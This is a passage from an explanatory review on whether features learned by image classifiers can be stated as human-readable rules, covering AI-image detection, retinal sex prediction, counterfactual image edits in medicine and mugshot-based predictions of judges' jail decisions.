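The names are also less precise than they seem. "Circle" in this study meant that the digit was 0, 6, 8 or 9, and nobody marked actual circles. The "circle" rule for the first network had 52 conditions and caught 30% of these digits. When the researchers tried 375 combinations of digits on another network, the rule for "0 or 5" caught 96% of its digits and the rule for "circle" caught 71%. Since a rule can pick out a pair with no obvious shared shape, finding one for "circle" doesn't show that the network detects circles.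 The rules are also hard to read. A typical condition is that unit 116 of a layer exceeds 16.14, and even a short list of such conditions can't be checked by eye, though Formica and colleagues consider the rules compact enough that engineers could probably interpret them.

### Adding up evidence from small patches

BagNets, which Brendel and Bethge introduced in 2019, fall between a network and a rule. A BagNet gives each small patch of a picture, for example 33 × 33 pixels, a score for every class. It then averages each class's scores over the picture, ignoring where the patches are, and chooses the class with the highest average. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the correct class was among the five with the highest averages for about 87% of pictures. This fits Zeng and colleagues' finding that cutting pictures into small squares and rearranging them has little effect on accuracy.

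Because the classifier's last step is an average over image patches, a researcher can list exactly how much each patch contributed, without choosing the baseline that integrated gradients requires. Some patches suggest a condition that can be put into words. For example, fingers against a green background were strong evidence for the tench, a fish that anglers often hold up in photographs.

The scoring of each patch remains unexplained. A colour patch of this size contains 3,267 numbers, and how a deep network turns them into scores is still as hard to put into words. A BagNet is also a new classifier, so its accuracy doesn't show that an ordinary network ignores the arrangement of the patches.

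### A rule in the frequency spectrum

Input statistics yielded a short rule for one practical task, telling generated faces from photographs. In *Watch your Up-Convolution*, Durall, Keuper and Keuper (2020) studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network learns to make pictures that a second network cannot tell from real ones.

The *power spectrum* records the squared strength of each wave pattern in a picture. Durall and colleagues averaged it over all directions to get one curve per picture, running from broad, gradual changes (low frequencies) to fine detail (high frequencies). The curve contains only second-order information. In photographs it normally falls steadily towards the high frequencies, but the high-frequency end of the curve for the GANs' pictures didn't match this pattern.

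The cause is how a GAN enlarges its pictures. It starts with a small grid of numbers and repeatedly doubles the grid's width and height. One method, the transposed convolution, inserts zeros between the values, then applies a learned filter. Another method fills the gaps with averages of neighbouring values before filtering. A row of two numbers, 3 and 1, illustrates what happens before the filter. The row's frequency components are the sum of the numbers, 4, and their difference, 2.

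| Row | Values | Constant | Slow wave | Fastest wave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enlarged with zeros | 3, 0, 1, 0 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Enlarged with averages | 3, 2, 1, 2 | 8 | 2 | 0 |

Inserting zeros copies the low-frequency part of the spectrum into the high frequencies, where it doesn't belong. Averaging removes the highest frequency. The learned filters could in principle correct these errors, but the usual 3 × 3 filters are too small.

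Durall and colleagues' detector turns a picture grey, calculates the curve and gives it to a support vector machine, a standard method that finds a boundary between two classes. It classified every test picture correctly in two collections of faces, Faces-HQ and CelebA. It needed only 16 labelled examples for Faces-HQ, but the real and generated pictures there came from different websites, so differences in how the sites handled files might have helped. The CelebA result is better evidence because the researchers trained four GANs themselves on the same collection of photographs. Even a program that grouped the curves without seeing any labels was 96% accurate on CelebA. The detector classified 85% of single frames correctly in videos where only the inner face had been altered.

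The detector uses the whole curve, but the plots suggest a rule that a person could apply with ordinary software: call a picture generated if the high-frequency end of its curve lies well above or well below that of real photographs. The rule needs both directions because the GANs trained on CelebA produced too much fine detail, while the generated pictures in Faces-HQ had too little.

The cause of the trace also suggested how to remove it. When Durall and colleagues penalised a GAN for errors in the spectrum and gave it three layers of 5 × 5 filters, it produced pictures with nearly correct curves. *Frequency-Domain AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) cites later work that removed the trace with a small change to the enlarging layer.

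### Does the rule still hold?

Most newer generators are diffusion models, which build a picture by removing noise in many steps. Enlarging can leave regular peaks in the spectrum as well as a distorted curve, but sources disagree about whether diffusion models produce strong peaks. *Beyond Spectral Peaks* (Mandelli, Vila-Portela and colleagues, 2025) reports strong peaks in the averaged spectra of many pictures from recent generators, including DALL·E 3, Flux 1.1 Pro and Stable Diffusion 3.5. These measurements carry more weight than the general remark in *From Detection to Localization* (2026), a survey of earlier work, that the peaks are weak or absent in diffusion models. *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (2026) reports that diffusion models also leave traces at low and middle frequencies, which a rule about high frequencies would miss.

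Mandelli and colleagues also built a detector that needs no training except to set a threshold. It filters out the gradual changes in a picture, calculates the spectrum and averages its strength at the points of a regular grid where peaks should appear. They set the threshold so that 5% of real photographs would be labelled generated. With an 8 × 8 grid, the rule caught 98% to 100% of pictures from DALL·E 3, Flux 1.1 Pro, Leonardo AI and Midjourney, 54% to 64% from three other generators, and only 30% from Starry AI. The average over all eight is about 76%. If false alarms stay at 5%, the rule would be right about 85% of the time on equal numbers of real and generated pictures. The share recovered would then be about 0.71, even when compared with a perfect detector.

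These figures apply only to unaltered files. JPEG compression works on blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and leaves its own regular pattern in the spectrum, which Mandelli and colleagues expect to fool their rule easily. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) says that blurring and resizing can also weaken or remove such traces. The rule still works for some generators, but it is unreliable for pictures that have been through a website or messaging app.

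Most neural detectors don't use this rule either. Mandelli and colleagues erased the peaks from generated pictures and ran five neural detectors that had done well on the originals. A detector that relied on the peaks should have missed many of the edited pictures. With the 16 × 16 grid of peaks erased, one detector's rate of catching generated pictures fell by an average of 51% and another's by 26%. The other three lost between 0% and 9%, while the simple rule built on the same grid lost 97%. So the peaks separate many generated pictures from real ones, but three of the detectors hardly rely on them, and what they use instead is unknown.

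### Detectors that learned the file format

Some detectors turned out to use properties that are easy to state. In *Fake or JPEG?* (2024), Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues examined GenImage, a large collection for training detectors. Its real photographs are JPEG files of many sizes, while its generated pictures are uncompressed and come in a single size per generator. They found the same difference in compression in five other collections. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) also warns that this difference can distort detectors' results.

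Grommelt and colleagues first compressed the generated pictures, and the detectors began to classify them as real. But compression might have destroyed genuine traces of the generator, so the researchers also compressed losslessly stored real photographs, which contain no such traces. A detector trained on Midjourney pictures classified 80.4% of these photographs as real before compression, 94.8% after light compression and 100% after heavy compression. Only the compression had changed, so it was a feature the detector used to classify pictures.

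Detectors also made more mistakes on real photographs that were close in size to the generated pictures they were trained on. One detector, trained on 128 × 128 pictures from a generator called BigGAN, classified most photographs as real, except very small ones with a side of 100 to 150 pixels.

Anyone can apply the rule "uncompressed and exactly 128 pixels square", and on GenImage it would pick out BigGAN's pictures well. But it would miss any of those pictures that someone had saved as a JPEG. When Grommelt and colleagues removed the differences in compression and size between real and generated pictures from the training data, the accuracy of two types of detector rose by more than 11 percentage points on pictures from generators they had not been trained on.

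## How were sex differences in retinal photographs put into words?

A fundus photograph shows the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Blood vessels branch out from the *optic disc*, a bright patch where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The *fovea*, a small pit that gives the sharpest vision, lies in the middle of an area called the *macula*. Eye doctors examine these photographs for disease but cannot tell from them whether a patient is a man or a woman. In 2018 Poplin and colleagues trained a network on about 1.8 million fundus photographs, and it predicted patients' sex with an AUC of 0.97.

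Poplin and colleagues' heatmaps highlighted the optic disc in 78% of the photographs they sampled and the vessels in 71%, and ophthalmologists often reported that the macula was highlighted too. Together, these are most of the named structures in a retinal photograph. Doctors guessed at cues ranging from the thickness of the optic nerve to traces of mascara.

### Which part of the eye matters?

Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), a team of clinicians, repeated the result without writing any code. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, they used a Google service that designs and trains a network automatically. They gave it 173,819 photographs from UK Biobank, a large British health study. The network reached an AUC of 0.93 and an accuracy of 86.5%.

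On 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, the network's accuracy was 78.6%. It was right about 85.4% of the eyes without disease at the fovea but only 69.4% of those with it. Korot and colleagues took this as a sign that the network uses the fovea. But it was trained mostly on healthy eyes, so it may have done worse on diseased eyes because there were few in its training data. A comparison with similar damage elsewhere on the retina would help to separate these explanations. The network's accuracy was also 77.0% on 714 photographs that specialists had rejected because they couldn't see the main structures well enough, so at least part of the cue is still present in poor photographs.

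Evidence from Singapore points more towards the optic disc. Betzler, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Gender Prediction for a Multiethnic Population via Deep Learning*, trained networks on photographs of different parts of the retina. For people under 65, the AUC was 0.91 for photographs centred on the disc, 0.89 for those centred on the macula and 0.85 for those of the outer retina. It fell to 0.69 on 649 photographs that left the disc out. So the disc seems to matter a great deal, but the rest of the retina also carries some information.

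In *Interpretable gender classification from retinal fundus images using BagNets*, Ilanchezian, Kobak and colleagues used a BagNet, which scores each small patch of a photograph separately. It did about as well as a standard network, so classifying the photographs doesn't require relations between distant parts, such as how far the disc is from the fovea. Patches of the disc gave most of the evidence for "male", and patches of the macula gave most of the evidence for "female". Which features of those patches the network used remained unknown.

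### Measuring features that doctors can name

Another approach is to ignore the network and measure properties that eye doctors already have words for. Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, measured 39 of them in the right eyes of 76 men and 36 women in Japan. They included the angles of the main vessels, the shape of the disc and the colour of eight small circles around it. A logistic regression then combined seven of these measurements into a score, with higher values meaning "male":

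score = −1.27 − 0.018G − 0.00057B + 14.9T₁ + 14.8T₂ + 0.41O − 1.13A + 0.014V

G and B are the green and blue brightness of the circle beside the disc, on the temple side. T₁ is the redness of that circle, calculated as R/(R + G + B), and T₂ is the redness of the circle above it. O is the disc's shortest diameter divided by its longest. A measures how closely the main arteries curve around the fovea, and V is the angle at which the upper artery leaves the disc.

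This is an explicit rule, but an expert needs about ten minutes to measure each photograph. Its AUC was 0.779, which Yamashita and colleagues call an accuracy of 77.9%, but AUC and accuracy are different measures. Always answering "male" would have had an accuracy of 68% on their sample.

With the published averages, the typical man scores about 13.0 and the typical woman about 11.6, and colour accounts for roughly 86% of the difference. Both scores are so far above zero that the formula as printed would classify almost everyone as male, so the constant may be a misprint. A misprint would not affect the AUC, because changing the constant doesn't change the order of the scores, but anyone applying the rule would need a new cut-off.

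Yamashita and colleagues suggest anatomical reasons for the differences. Men tend to have a thinner layer of tissue behind the retina, so the large vessels in that layer show through and make the picture redder. Women's eyes are shaped more like a rugby ball, which may bring the arteries closer to the macula.

In a letter with the same title, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) described their own search, which started from a network that was 82.9% accurate on UK Biobank photographs. They covered parts of 120 photographs with grey squares and recorded how the network's score changed. Covering the area around the disc had the strongest effect in 80% of the photographs, and the centre of the macula stood out in about half. They then marked the disc and fovea by hand in 15,000 photographs, but the positions and sizes of the two, and the distance between them, hardly separated the sexes.

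After looking through hundreds of photographs that the network had classified correctly and confidently, they noticed the angles between the vessels leaving the disc. The angle between two veins on the side nearer the nose was the easiest for people to judge, and it tended to be wider in men. They found no difference in colour, probably because their processing of the photographs had evened it out. The network therefore reached 82.9% without most of the colour differences that the Japanese formula depends on.

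Dieck and colleagues tested the vein rule in an online quiz. After a tutorial and 50 practice photographs with feedback, 210 people classified 50 more by sex. Their average accuracy was 54%, and ophthalmologists did no better than the others. Combining everyone's answers raised accuracy to 58%. If the sexes were equally common, chance accuracy was 50%, and the average participant's margin above chance was about 12% of the network's.

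### A score for how male or female an eye looks

Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2024), in *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters*, turned the regression into a *fundus sex index* from 0 (masculine) to 1 (feminine). They used 42 measurements from 1,653 people aged 40 or over on the Japanese island of Kumejima, and the regression had an AUC of 0.80. Men averaged 0.35 on the index and women 0.64. The standard deviation was 0.23 in each group, so many men had a more "feminine" retina than many women.

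The index helps test whether the measured features are signs of something else, such as body size. Taller people had more masculine retinas overall (a correlation of −0.40), but the correlation was close to zero within each sex, so height and the index are related only because both differ between the sexes. Eyeball length correlated weakly with the index within each sex (−0.12 in men and −0.13 in women), so eye size may explain a small part of it.

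In a follow-up, *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (2026), the index was higher in women with high blood pressure than in women without it (0.68 against 0.63), and higher still in women with diabetes (0.74). But only 27 women had diabetes, and the study included many comparisons. When Yamashita and colleagues analysed sex, age, smoking and the two illnesses together, only sex was related to the index. They acknowledge that some findings may be due to chance.

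### From heatmaps to tested hypotheses

Any search through many candidate features can produce false findings. When no difference exists, a test with a 5% threshold still finds one about one time in 20, so 39 such tests would produce about two false findings. The 2020 study found significant sex differences in 25 of its 39 measurements, far more than chance would explain. But it didn't correct for the number of tests, and it had no second sample to show which results would replicate.

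Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), designed a procedure to deal with this. It has four phases, and the last two each use photographs that no earlier phase has used:

1. **Development.** They trained a network on photographs of healthy eyes, leaving out diseased ones so that it could not use differences in how often men and women get eye diseases. The AUC was 0.66 on photographs from a public collection and 0.73 on photographs from a Vancouver hospital.
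2. **Inspiration.** They looked at the network's heatmaps and at photographs altered to look more male or female to the network, and wrote down 14 hypotheses.
3. **Exploration.** They tested all 14 on 100 new photographs and kept those that showed a difference.
4. **Verification.** They tested the remaining hypotheses on another 400 photographs, this time correcting for the number of tests.

The heatmaps highlighted the disc, the vessels and sometimes the fovea in both sexes. They are weak evidence by themselves, because the method combines Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation, which can highlight sharp edges even in an untrained network. The disc and vessels have some of the sharpest edges in the picture. The altered photographs showed more specific differences. The "male" versions gained thick, vessel-like tubes and a sharper disc, while the disc faded in the "female" versions.

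Delavari and colleagues used these impressions only as a source of ideas, and turned them into quantities that software could measure. "The vessels are more prominent in males" became ten hypotheses about how much of each region the vessels cover, how long they are and how often they branch. "The disc is more prominent" became four more, including that the area around the disc is darker. To test this, they converted each photograph to greyscale, adjusted it to a standard average brightness and measured the brightness of a ring extending from the edge of the disc to 1.4 times its radius.

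With 14 independent tests, the chance of at least one false finding would be 51%. A strict correction at the exploration stage could have removed small but real differences, so the researchers used the first 100 photographs only to draw up a shortlist. They report that nine hypotheses passed, but their table shows ten below the 5% threshold, and the text and tables differ on which nine went forward. Each effect size below is the difference between the male and female averages, divided by the standard deviation.

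| Difference in male eyes | First 100 photographs | Next 400 photographs | Verified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More points where vessels branch or end | 0.98 | 0.30 | Yes |
| More vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 | Yes |
| Darker area around the disc | 0.35 | 0.24 | Yes |
| Greater total vessel length | 0.79 | 0.21 | Yes |
| More vessel cover, upper temple side | 0.61 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Larger disc | 0.71 | 0.12 | No |
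| More vessel cover, lower temple side | 0.51 | 0.05, reversed | No |
| Smaller vessel-free zone at the fovea | 0.55 | 0.02, reversed | No |
| More vessel cover overall | 0.59 | 0.01 | No |

Every effect shrank in the new sample, and some vanished. Such shrinkage is expected when the largest differences are picked from a small sample, because chance helps make them large. Without the new photographs, the finding about the vessel-free zone would have looked well supported.

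The last phase corrects the nine p values with the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which aims to keep false findings to no more than 5% of the reported ones on average. The method ranks the p values from smallest to largest, multiplies each by nine and divides it by its rank. The smallest, about 0.0015, becomes 0.014, and the fifth, about 0.027, becomes 0.048, just below the 5% threshold.

Two of the five findings, those for total vessel length and vessel cover, are less secure than the others. The published p values match one-sided tests, which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction. That is defensible because the hypotheses specified a direction, but these two results would have missed the significance threshold in two-sided tests. An earlier version of the paper, *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (2023), reports that the 400 photographs came from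 only 297 people. Two eyes from one person tend to be alike, so treating them as separate cases makes the results look more certain than they are. Vessel length, branches and branching points are also closely related, so the five findings may amount to little more than richer vessels and a darker area around the disc.

### Teaching the features to eye doctors

Delavari and colleagues then taught these features to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. In each trial, participants saw a man's eye and a woman's eye side by side and tried to pick the man's. They did 100 trials without feedback, had about 15 minutes of training and did another 100 trials. The training was a short illustrated presentation describing features such as the brighter area around the disc in women, followed by 50 practice pairs with feedback.

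| Group | Before | During practice | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 26 ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 74.3% | 65.9% |
| 31 non-experts | 52.0% | 80.2% | 66.2% |

Both groups started at about chance level and improved by the same amount, so years of examining retinas gave the ophthalmologists no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this with chick sexing, where novices could also apply the rule once someone told them what to look for. General skill at recognising unfamiliar objects didn't predict how much people improved.

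The experiment doesn't show how much the words contributed. Biederman and Shiffrar's novices had only a written sheet, but these participants also saw 50 pairs with the answers, and no group practised without the descriptions. The vein quiz also included 50 practice trials with feedback and produced much less learning, which suggests that feedback alone isn't enough. But its players saw one photograph at a time instead of two, so they had half as many examples and a harder judgement. If people's impressions of the two sexes follow bell curves of equal width, 66% on pairs would correspond to about 61% on single photographs, and the gap between the two studies would be about 7 points.

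### How much of the network's performance is explained?

The AUC measures how often a classifier picks the man's eye from a random pair, so the participants' score is equivalent to an AUC of 0.66. Delavari and colleagues' network also reached 0.66 on the public collection. It reached 0.73 on the Vancouver photographs, and people recovered about 70% of that performance above chance. The researchers consider this consistent with people having adopted everything the researchers had extracted from the network.

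But that network was weak, trained on only 3,306 photographs. Compared with Poplin and colleagues' 0.97, the share recovered is about a third for the trained participants and about 65% for the Kumejima measurements. These shares are rough because the studies tested different people in different ways.

| Study | People tested | Method | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poplin and colleagues | UK and US, average age 57 | Network | 0.97 |
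| Korot and colleagues | UK, average age 56 | Network | 0.93 |
| Betzler and colleagues | Singapore, aged 40 and over | Network | 0.87 per photograph, 0.94 per person |
| Delavari and colleagues | Vancouver, average age 82 | Network | 0.73 |
| Yamashita and colleagues, 2020 | Japan, average age 26 | Measured features | 0.78 |
| Yamashita and colleagues, 2024 | Kumejima, average age 53 | Measured features | 0.80 |

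Age alone can change the result. In Singapore, the AUC per person was 0.96 for people under 65 and 0.90 for older people. Scoring each person instead of each photograph raised the AUC by 0.07. The type of image also matters. According to *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, Munk and colleagues' networks reached 0.80 with photographs and 0.90 with three-dimensional scans of the retina. Most participants in the 2020 Japanese study were short-sighted, which affects the shape of the eye. A fair comparison would apply the measured rule and a strong network to the same photographs, but none of these studies reports one.

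The verified features seem too weak to explain a strong network's performance. If all five were independent and followed bell curves, the best combination would have an AUC of about 0.65. Using only the two most distinct, the number of branching points and the darkness around the disc, would give about 0.61. The trained participants did slightly better than either figure, so they may have judged the features better than the software or picked up other cues during practice.

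The exploration and verification phases compare men's eyes with women's without involving the network, so they don't test whether the network uses the features. The earlier version of the paper used a different type of network and reports the same five results with the same effect sizes. A connection is plausible because the features came from studying a network, but they could merely correlate with what it uses. The difference in ages adds to the doubt, because the network was trained on two groups with average ages of 57 and 82, while the people in the exploration and verification photographs averaged 43.

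To find out, a researcher could lighten the area around the disc or remove some vessel branches and see whether the network's answer changes. Dieck and colleagues tested one possible cue without editing any pictures. In women with two X chromosomes, each cell switches one of them off, and they wondered whether this left a patchy pattern that the network could detect. They ran the network on photographs of 36 people with Turner syndrome, who have only one X chromosome and so cannot have such a pattern. The network still classified 33 as female, which makes the pattern an unlikely explanation. Their quiz players and the network were not generally confident about the same photographs, which gives no sign that they were using the same cue.

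### Diabetic eyes

The procedure could be more useful where a sex difference might affect treatment. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) applied its first steps to eyes with diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina's small vessels caused by diabetes. They selected 2,967 photographs so that the men and women were similar in age, ethnicity, blood sugar and severity of disease. A network first trained on everyday photographs reached an AUC of 0.72, and one first trained to predict sex from photographs of healthy eyes reached 0.75.

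The heatmaps highlighted the macula in women and the disc and outer vessels in men. Delavari and colleagues suggest that diabetic women may therefore be more prone to swelling of the macula, and diabetic men to abnormal new vessels. They contrast these maps with their earlier ones for healthy eyes, which highlighted the same structures in both sexes. However, the patch-based network of Ilanchezian and colleagues, who were not studying diabetic eyes, had already produced the same split between disc and macula, so the pattern may have little to do with diabetes. Delavari and colleagues have not yet turned the maps into measurements and tested these on new patients, and they say that the specific features behind the pattern remain unclear.

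## Can edited images show people a feature they can then name?

A *counterfactual image* is an input edited as little as possible so that a classifier's output changes. Delavari and colleagues got their more specific ideas about male and female retinas from such images. Unlike a heatmap, an edit shows what has to change and in which direction. *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2024) gives the example of a network that estimates age from photographs. Its saliency map highlighted almost the whole face, because nearly every part of a face changes with age, while an edited picture showed the same man looking older.

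### Why the edit needs an image generator

Editing a picture by following the gradient of the class score usually adds noise that nobody can see. The gradient is calculated as for a heatmap, and every pixel is moved slightly in the direction that raises the score. Suppose a score of 0 means that the classifier is undecided and 5 means that it is over 99% certain. Suppose also that in a 512 × 512 picture, changing any one pixel by a single grey level out of 256 moves the score by only 0.0001. Changing all 262,144 pixels by one level, each in the direction that raises the score, then raises it by about 26, yet the picture looks the same. Larger steps don't help. When Ludwig and Mullainathan used this method to move a face towards a different age, the result no longer looked like a realistic face.

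The gradient ignores the fact that most combinations of pixel values are not pictures of anything. An image generator G turns a much shorter list of numbers, w, into a picture, and after training on faces it draws a plausible face for almost any w. The edit then changes w instead of the pixels:

w_new = w + η ∂S(G(w))/∂w

Here S is the class score and η is the step size. The generator can't easily adjust thousands of pixels independently, but it can lengthen hair or add wrinkles, so an edit has to raise the score by changing something that varies between real faces. The drawback is that an edit can't show a feature the generator is unable to draw.

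### Changing one property at a time

An edit of this kind may add glasses, remove a beard and lighten the skin at once, and a viewer can't tell which change mattered. Google researchers designed StylEx, described in *Explaining in Style* (2021), to separate such changes. StylEx builds on StyleGAN2, an image generator in which several thousand numbers, called style coordinates, control each picture. Changing one coordinate often changes a single visible property, such as whether a cat's mouth is open.

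A generator trained only to draw realistic pictures may leave out subtle details that the classifier uses, so the researchers brought the classifier into the training. An encoder turns a photograph x into a short list of numbers. The generator receives this list together with the classifier's output for x, and redraws the photograph as x′. Training penalises the generator if x′ looks artificial, if it differs from x, or if the classifier gives a different answer for it. The last penalty is

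L_cls = D_KL[C(x′) ‖ C(x)]

where C is the classifier's output and D_KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If the classifier is 90% sure that a leaf is sick but only 50% sure about the redrawn leaf, the penalty is 0.51. If the two answers match, it is zero.

A search called AttFind then looks for the coordinates that matter for a class, say "dog":

1. Collect pictures that the classifier does not call dogs.
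2. Raise and lower each style coordinate in turn, and record the average change in the "dog" score.
3. Keep the coordinate with the largest average effect, and set aside the pictures whose score it changed a lot.
4. Repeat with the remaining pictures.

Setting pictures aside keeps the search from finding the same explanation repeatedly. AttFind also discards a coordinate if raising and lowering it both increase the score.

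The researchers tested whether changing the ten best coordinates could reverse the classifier's decision on 1,000 pictures, and repeated the test with a generator trained without the classifier. They also showed people animations of one coordinate changing and asked which of two other animations showed the same change, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Classifier | Decisions reversed, generator trained without the classifier | Decisions reversed, StylEx | People matching the change correctly |
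| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perceived gender | 83% | 83% | 96% |
| Perceived age | 93% | 94% | 98% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 58% | 91% | 92% |
| Cats or dogs | 16% | 25% | 93% |
| Species of wild cat | 19% | 67% | not tested |
| Swelling of the macula | 0% | 100% | not tested |

Including the classifier made little difference to the generator for faces but a large difference for retinas. Without it, the generator produced only healthy retinas, so no edit could show the disease. Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that reversing 94% of the classifier's cat-or-dog decisions required changing 40 coordinates.

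If changing the coordinates reverses the classifier's decision, then they control features it uses, but it may also use others. For example, drawing thick glasses on a face may outweigh many other signs of age that the classifier normally uses.

In another test, people described the most prominent change in one to four words. Everyone used the word "glasses" for the top coordinate of the age classifier. For every coordinate but one, all the descriptions shared a word. When an older method chose the coordinates, this was true of fewer than half of them. This test used only faces, cats and dogs, because people know these well and were likely to choose the same words. The agreement therefore shows that StylEx can isolate a feature that people can already name, but it is weaker evidence about features that are new to them.

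### Medical images and a panel of experts

Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, applied StylEx to medical images in which doctors don't always know what to look for. They trained a classifier and checked that it performed well, trained StylEx on the same images, searched for influential coordinates, and showed the edits to a panel of clinicians, engineers and social scientists. The clinicians first described what changed. Each panel member then reviewed the notes alone, and the panel discussed why the change might be related to the prediction.

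They applied the workflow to eight tasks. The changes in the table are those that raised the classifier's prediction.

| Picture | Prediction | AUC | Visible change | Panel's reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Front of the eye | Cataract | 0.87 | Spokes in the lens; dimmer reflection from the pupil | Known signs |
| Front of the eye | Low haemoglobin | 0.79 | Fainter vessels on the white of the eye | Known sign |
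| | | | Thicker eyeliner | Confound |
| Front of the eye | Poorly controlled diabetes | 0.70 | Thinner pale ring around the cornea | Effect of how patients were selected |
| | | | Paler edge of the eyelid | Possible discovery |
| Retina | Smoking | 0.71 | Wider veins | Known sign |
| Retina | High blood pressure | 0.78 | Narrower arteries | Known sign |
| Retina | Male sex | 0.94 | More visible vessels behind the retina | Possible discovery |
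| Chest X-ray | Abnormality | 0.97 | Larger left side of the heart; wider centre of the chest | Known signs |
| | | | Darker picture | Probable confound |
| Chest X-ray | Black patient | 0.96 | More distinct bones | Cause unclear |
| | | | Lower collarbones; smaller upper lungs | Probable confounds |

The known signs are a check on the method, because nobody gave the software any information about them. The confounds show that describing a feature correctly is not enough to explain it. Everyone could see that the eyeliner was getting thicker. To explain why, Lang and colleagues used a classifier that also predicted sex, and found that thicker eyeliner raised its score for "female" too. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, so the eyeliner was probably a proxy for sex.

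The panel had expected the corneal ring to go with higher blood sugar, not lower, because both tend to increase with age. It then considered the source of the pictures, a screening programme for diabetic eye disease that referred its sickest patients elsewhere. The older patients who remained therefore tended to be healthier. The height of the collarbones probably reflects the direction of the X-ray beam, a likely cue for race discussed in an earlier section. Collarbones appear higher in X-rays taken from the front at the bedside, and these made up 76% of the pictures of White patients but 69% of those of Black patients.

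Lang and colleagues say that the finding about vessels behind the retina is the reverse of what previous research suggested. But it agrees with the Japanese measurements described in the previous section, which Yamashita and colleagues explained by the deeper vessels showing through more in men. The feature is more credible because two such different methods agree. However, the panel suspected that short sight or pigmentation might differ between the men and women in the data.

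The table makes naming look easier than it was, because one expert in each field chose which edits the panel would discuss, partly by how clear the change was. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that for some other edits, experts could see the change in the animation but could not clearly describe or explain it. They also describe even a simple change inconsistently, calling the darker X-rays overexposed in their results and underexposed in their abstract. "Darker" is the safer term for a rule because software can measure it.

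### Mugshots and decisions about jail

Ludwig and Mullainathan were wary of relying on their own interpretations of edited pictures, because people can read their own ideas into such pictures, as they do with inkblots. So they paid strangers to name the differences and other strangers to check the names.

The data covered 51,751 arrests in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, from 2017 to 2020. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will await trial in jail or at home, and judges jailed 23.3% of the defendants in the main test set. A model that used the charge, criminal record, age, gender and mugshot predicted these decisions with an AUC of 0.780. A network that used only the mugshot reached 0.625. Since chance gives an AUC of 0.5, the face accounts for (0.625 − 0.5) / (0.780 − 0.5), or 44.6%, of the full model's improvement over chance. Measured by R², the proportion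 of variance explained, the share is 27.3%. The jailing rate was 20.4 percentage points higher for the quarter of defendants the mugshot network scored highest than for the quarter it scored lowest. The gap between people arrested for violent and nonviolent crimes was only 4.8 points.

The network predicts what judges do, unlike the "criminality" classifiers described earlier, whose makers claimed to recognise criminals. Its score also correlates with whether released defendants are arrested again, but Ludwig and Mullainathan estimate that this correlation is only about half as strong as it would be if judges used the face only to assess risk.

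Familiar factors explained part of the variation in the network's predictions. Gender alone explained 19.5%. Adding age, race, skin tone, ratings of four impressions such as trustworthiness, and people's own guesses about whom the judge would jail raised this only to 22.3%. When guessing between two real mugshots of people matched on gender, race and age, participants picked the jailed defendant 51.4% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

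To find out what else the network used, Ludwig and Mullainathan trained a generator on the mugshots and altered artificial faces to raise or lower the predicted chance of jail. In one pair, the predicted chance was 13% for one face and 41% for the other. They had first tested the procedure on age, where they knew the answer. Participants picked the older face 97.8% of the time, and 81.5% of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour.

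In the jail case, 54 people each saw 50 pairs of images, guessed which defendant in each pair would be detained, and were told the answer each time. Their accuracy started close to chance and reached 67% after 30 pairs. They then wrote down what they thought differed between the images. Three assistants who did not know the findings sorted the answers into categories. Nearly 40% of the participants had named the same feature, how *well-groomed* the defendant looked.

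As a check on the name, 343 new people rated the real mugshots for grooming on a nine-point scale. An increase of one standard deviation in the rating was associated with a 1.74 percentage point drop in the predicted chance of jail, and controlling for all the familiar features hardly changed this. Attractiveness no longer made a difference once grooming was included, which suggests that "well-groomed" is the better name for what the network had picked up.

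But individual raters barely agreed, with a correlation of only 0.14 between two people's ratings of the same mugshots. The main test set had about 11 ratings per mugshot, so by the standard formula their average has a reliability of 11 × 0.14 / (1 + 10 × 0.14), or 0.64. Measuring grooming fairly well from the phrase alone therefore takes a crowd rather than one person. By the definition used here, the feature is only weakly human-statable.

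To find a second feature, Ludwig and Mullainathan had to keep grooming out of the next set of edits. The generated faces had no grooming ratings, and software that estimated the ratings was off by 0.63 points on average, an error that would build up over hundreds of small steps. So they trained a new network on pairs of defendants, one jailed and one released, who had the same grooming and skin tone. This network couldn't use grooming to tell them apart, so edits that followed its predictions had to show something else. Another 52 people examined the new pairs and often mentioned wider, rounder or puffier faces, a feature named *heavy-faced*. Independent ratings of real mugshots confirmed that this feature was also related to the original network's predictions. Judges were more likely to release people with heavier faces.

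Staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society had not known of either feature. In another experiment, people playing the judge saw criminal records alongside mugshots that Ludwig and Mullainathan had edited at random. Participants were more likely to jail defendants who looked less well-groomed or less heavy-faced. This is good evidence that the visible changes influence people, though the participants were not judges.

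### How much do the two names explain?

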